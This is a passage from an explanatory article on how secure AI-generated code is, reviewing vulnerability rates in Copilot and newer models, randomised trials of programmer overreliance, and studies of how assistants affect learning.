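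Fu and colleagues also tested whether Copilot Chat could fix weaknesses in Copilot's code. Its built-in fix command removed 19.3% of 295 weaknesses. When the researchers pasted in the scanning tools' warnings, Copilot Chat removed 55.5%, so much of the difficulty seems to have been finding the flaws.

### Rates in newer models

Giving successive models the same tasks provides the most direct evidence of progress. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models released between 2024 and August 2026 on 119 short tasks in five programming languages, using prompts that did not mention security. The researchers ran each program twice, once to check whether it worked and once against an attack, which avoids counting purely theoretical flaws.

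Among the newest flagship models of the seven developers studied, the share of programs that worked but did not withstand the attack ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's share had fallen by 17.5 percentage points since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Google's had barely changed, because its models had improved at writing working code about as fast as at writing secure code. Newer models also brought back some old flaws, and nearly all of these models still wrote code that let an attacker forge log entries.

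Results are much worse on tasks based on real vulnerabilities. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six AI agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, ranging from writing a single function to writing a whole project. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure on only 25.1% of tasks. Every agent wrote working but insecure code on at least 48% of them. Although this is higher than Copilot's 40%, it does not show that AI-generated code has become less secure since 2021, because Copilot was tested on different tasks that only required completing short fragments.

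## Whether programmers relied on it too much

The 40% figure describes what Copilot suggested in risky situations. How much of that vulnerable code reached finished programs depended on how well programmers checked it. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output without the checking it needs. Two small randomised trials tested whether people wrote less secure programs with AI suggestions. One found little sign of harm and the other found some, but neither result is firm. The evidence that people learn less when an assistant helps with their code is stronger, but it concerns later chat assistants, not Copilot.

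### The first warning

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's researchers called overreliance one of the key risks of Codex. They worried that users, particularly novices, would rely on code that looked right but did not do what they wanted. At launch, GitHub warned that Copilot did not test its suggestions, which left users to check the code themselves.

Reminding users of a model's limits is easy, but the researchers thought it would take experiments to learn how to keep users vigilant in practice. They expected vigilance to be harder to maintain as models improved because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when there is reason to doubt it. A programmer who finds a mistake in only one of every three hundred suggestions may stop looking for them.

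### A trial with students writing C

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. The program had to store its items in a linked list, where each item records the location in memory of the next one. C programmers often get these locations wrong. The researchers randomly gave half of the students an editor in which a Codex model suggested code in grey text, much as Copilot does. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 produced code for analysis, 29 in each group.

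Three of the researchers read all the programs together, without knowing which group each came from. They counted a flaw as severe if its type was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. The assisted group averaged fewer severe flaws per line of code than the control group, by as much as 22% in functions that passed the basic tests.

Sandoval and colleagues judged the assistant's safety using a method from medicine, where researchers often need to show that a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. They set the limit at 10% more flaws per line than in the control group. For functions that compiled, they could rule out a larger increase (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the tests, which people are more likely to use, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

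The result also depends on counting flaws per line. Counted per function, the assisted group had a slightly higher number of severe flaws than the control group. The paper's totals give 2.21 against 2.09, while adding up its individual rows, which do not match those totals, gives 1.96 against 1.81. That is an increase of 6% to 8%, and with groups this small, the true increase could exceed the 10% limit. The paper's statement that "the use of LLMs does not introduce new security risks" is therefore too strong, even for this one task.

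Sandoval and colleagues also attributed 63% of the flaws in the assisted group's programs to code that the students wrote themselves and 36% to suggestions that they accepted, with or without changes. The students wrote 60% of the lines themselves and took about 34% from suggestions, so the two kinds of code had flaws at nearly the same rate.

In one common flaw, many students stored the memory location of an item's name instead of copying the name, so the list could end up pointing to memory that the program had since released for other uses. Of the 24 assisted students whose final code had this flaw, 17 had first encountered it in a suggestion. The model suggested it 69 times to one student, who accepted it five times, and four instances remained in the finished program.

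The researchers also had the same model write the program without a person, keeping any function that compiled. In the five programs they checked, the model also made about two severe flaws per function. The assisted group did not do clearly better than the model alone, which suggests that the students were not good at spotting bad suggestions. However, five programs are too few for a precise comparison, and the students had written most of their code themselves.

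### A trial with security tasks

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They gave 47 people, mostly university students, up to two hours for short tasks that were easy to solve insecurely. They randomly assigned 33 to use a Codex assistant and 14 to a control group. The table gives the share of fully secure answers on the five tasks they analysed. The combined percentages pool the answers to all five.

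| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it | p-value | Threshold for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Limiting file access (Python) | 12% | 29% | 0.562 | 0.05 |
| Adding to an SQL database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Formatting a number (C) | 21% | 14% | 0.254 | 0.03 |
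| All five combined | 19% | 31% | 0.056 | 0.05 |

The p-values come from an analysis that adjusts for whether people had taken a security class, whether they were students and how long they had been programming. Because the researchers ran five tests, they used a standard correction that requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.01. The encryption result, at 0.018, was above that threshold, and the results for the other tasks were far above theirs. The combined result was just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

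According to the abstract, however, people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". The rates of some specific mistakes did differ significantly in simpler comparisons. For example, 36% of the assisted group wrote database code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the control group (p = 0.041). But that 7% was one person out of 14, and if two more had made the mistake, the share would have been 21%. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, and the combined difference is large, so the assistant probably did some harm on tasks like these, but the trial was too small to establish that.

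The transcripts show how the assistant could have led people to submit insecure code. On the file task, participants had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "safedir". One participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added the restriction to the request. The participant accepted the new code, which checked only that the file's path began with the folder's name. A path can begin that way and still lead out of the folder, because two dots in it mean "go up one level". On the signing task, another participant added a line missing from the assistant's code, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer.

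Perry and colleagues also found that, on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Within the assisted group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure ones, with average ratings of 4.0 against 1.5 on the file task and 3.5 against 1.0 on the signing task. However, only four assisted people solved the file task securely and only one solved the signing task securely, so the lower averages are based on very few people.

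Trust may not have caused the insecure answers either. Someone who knows little about security is more likely to write insecure code and has less reason to doubt the assistant's code. On the database task, participants with security experience copied about 7% of the assistant's outputs, and those without it copied 25%.

### Why the two trials may disagree

The results may not conflict, since both are close to the threshold for statistical significance. If the difference is real, the programming language is one likely reason. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their C task. Students writing C make many memory errors unaided, so an assistant that makes them equally often does not change the total much. Encryption and signing depend more on choosing the right library, a package of ready-made code. The assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure,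 and someone who pastes in working code may never see the warning.

The conditions also differed. Sandoval's students had two weeks and saw suggestions a few lines at a time inside the program they were writing. Perry's participants had two hours, typed requests into a separate panel and could copy whole answers from it. Perry's assistant used the more capable of the two Codex models, so a weaker model does not explain the worse result. Neither trial tested Copilot itself, and they differed in too many ways for anyone to tell which difference mattered.

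Programmers were careless about security long before Copilot existed. Perry and colleagues cite research on Android apps in which 15.4% contained code copied from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those had vulnerabilities. An assistant that replaces this kind of copying could leave security no worse. Both trials compared the assistant with ordinary web use, because their control groups could search the web. In Sandoval's trial, security was about the same with either. In Perry's, it seemed to be worse with the assistant, and some people in the control group found the secure solution to the file task by searching.

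### How people checked suggestions

Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022), in *Grounded Copilot*, watched 20 programmers use Copilot and found that they checked its suggestions differently depending on whether they already knew what to write. When they did, they used Copilot to write it faster. They quickly scanned suggestions for the function names or general structure they expected, then accepted them or kept typing. When they were unsure how to proceed, they used Copilot to explore, and read suggestions line by line, ran the code or looked up the documentation.

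Both habits leave room for security flaws. A quick glance can confirm that a database function has the expected structure, but an unsafe function often has the same structure. Programmers read more carefully mostly when working with unfamiliar code, where they were least able to recognise a flaw. Some also opened a panel of up to ten suggestions and took a recurring pattern as a sign that it was right. This is risky because a model can repeat a mistake just as consistently, as Copilot did in Pearce's folder-listing scenario.

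A few participants in Barke and colleagues' study clearly relied on Copilot too much. One, who made less progress than anyone else on the same task, admitted to being "a little too reliant on Copilot". Another accepted code that opened a file for reading only, could not work out why writing to it failed, and spent a long time on an unrelated fix. But three of the 20 participants had switched Copilot off before the study, partly because its constant suggestions distracted them.

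*Reading Between the Lines* (2022) studied 21 programmers at a large organisation, who each did a short task with Copilot and then labelled a recording of their own session. They spent 22.4% of the time verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. So most of them were not accepting code without checking it. The study did not measure whether this checking caught security flaws.

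The programmers also often accepted a suggestion first and thought about it later, sometimes because Copilot was offering a function one line at a time and they wanted to see the rest. They went back to check immediately in 53% of these cases. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked beforehand. Another weakness of the acceptance rate as a measure of usefulness is that it counts code the programmer has not yet judged.

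Sandoval and colleagues saw no sign that their students spent the time they saved on review, although programmers can do so and this is a common argument in Copilot's favour. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a later study of AI tools from JetBrains, which found that users typed more per hour but ran their code less often. The review suggests they may have trusted the tools too much. They may also have had fewer errors to fix, since people often run a program to find out why it is failing.

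### What learners lose

Beginners who let an assistant do their exercises may never learn enough to check its work. Educators had reason to raise this concern early. Perry and colleagues cite *The Robots Are Coming* (Finnie-Ansley and colleagues, 2022), which examined what Codex meant for introductory programming courses. Sandoval and colleagues cite another study, in which work produced with the language model GPT-J passed introductory assignments and was not flagged by a widely used plagiarism checker.

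The most direct test came later, in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers, do two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about 15 percentage points (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, and a summary by Anthropic gives averages of 50% for the assisted group and 67% for the others. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

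The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill people most need to supervise an AI system. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the control group had more practice. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical assisted participant ran into one. Tamkin worked at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research in an Anthropic fellowship, so any commercial bias would probably have worked against this finding.

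Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the control group. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the main result because participants chose their own approach, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been better programmers or more interested in learning. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it did not measure whether anyone became a worse programmer over months or years.

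Research on students fits the main finding. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with ChatGPT scored much higher on programming tasks than 26 without AI, but only 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall a line of their code immediately afterwards, compared with 85% of the others. In a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. People who cannot recall any of their program may not have learned much about how it works, although remembering exact lines is a poor test of skill. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents also let students finish tasks without understanding the code.

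Some evidence suggests that AI use can also accompany better skills. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied the records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, between 2018 and 2025, looking for signs of AI use such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among newer users who reached the ICPC, a university contest, those whose practice had shifted more towards these signs tended to perform better without AI. Yao's explanation is that people who used AI to support their practice qualified for the contest, while those who used it to avoid practising did not.
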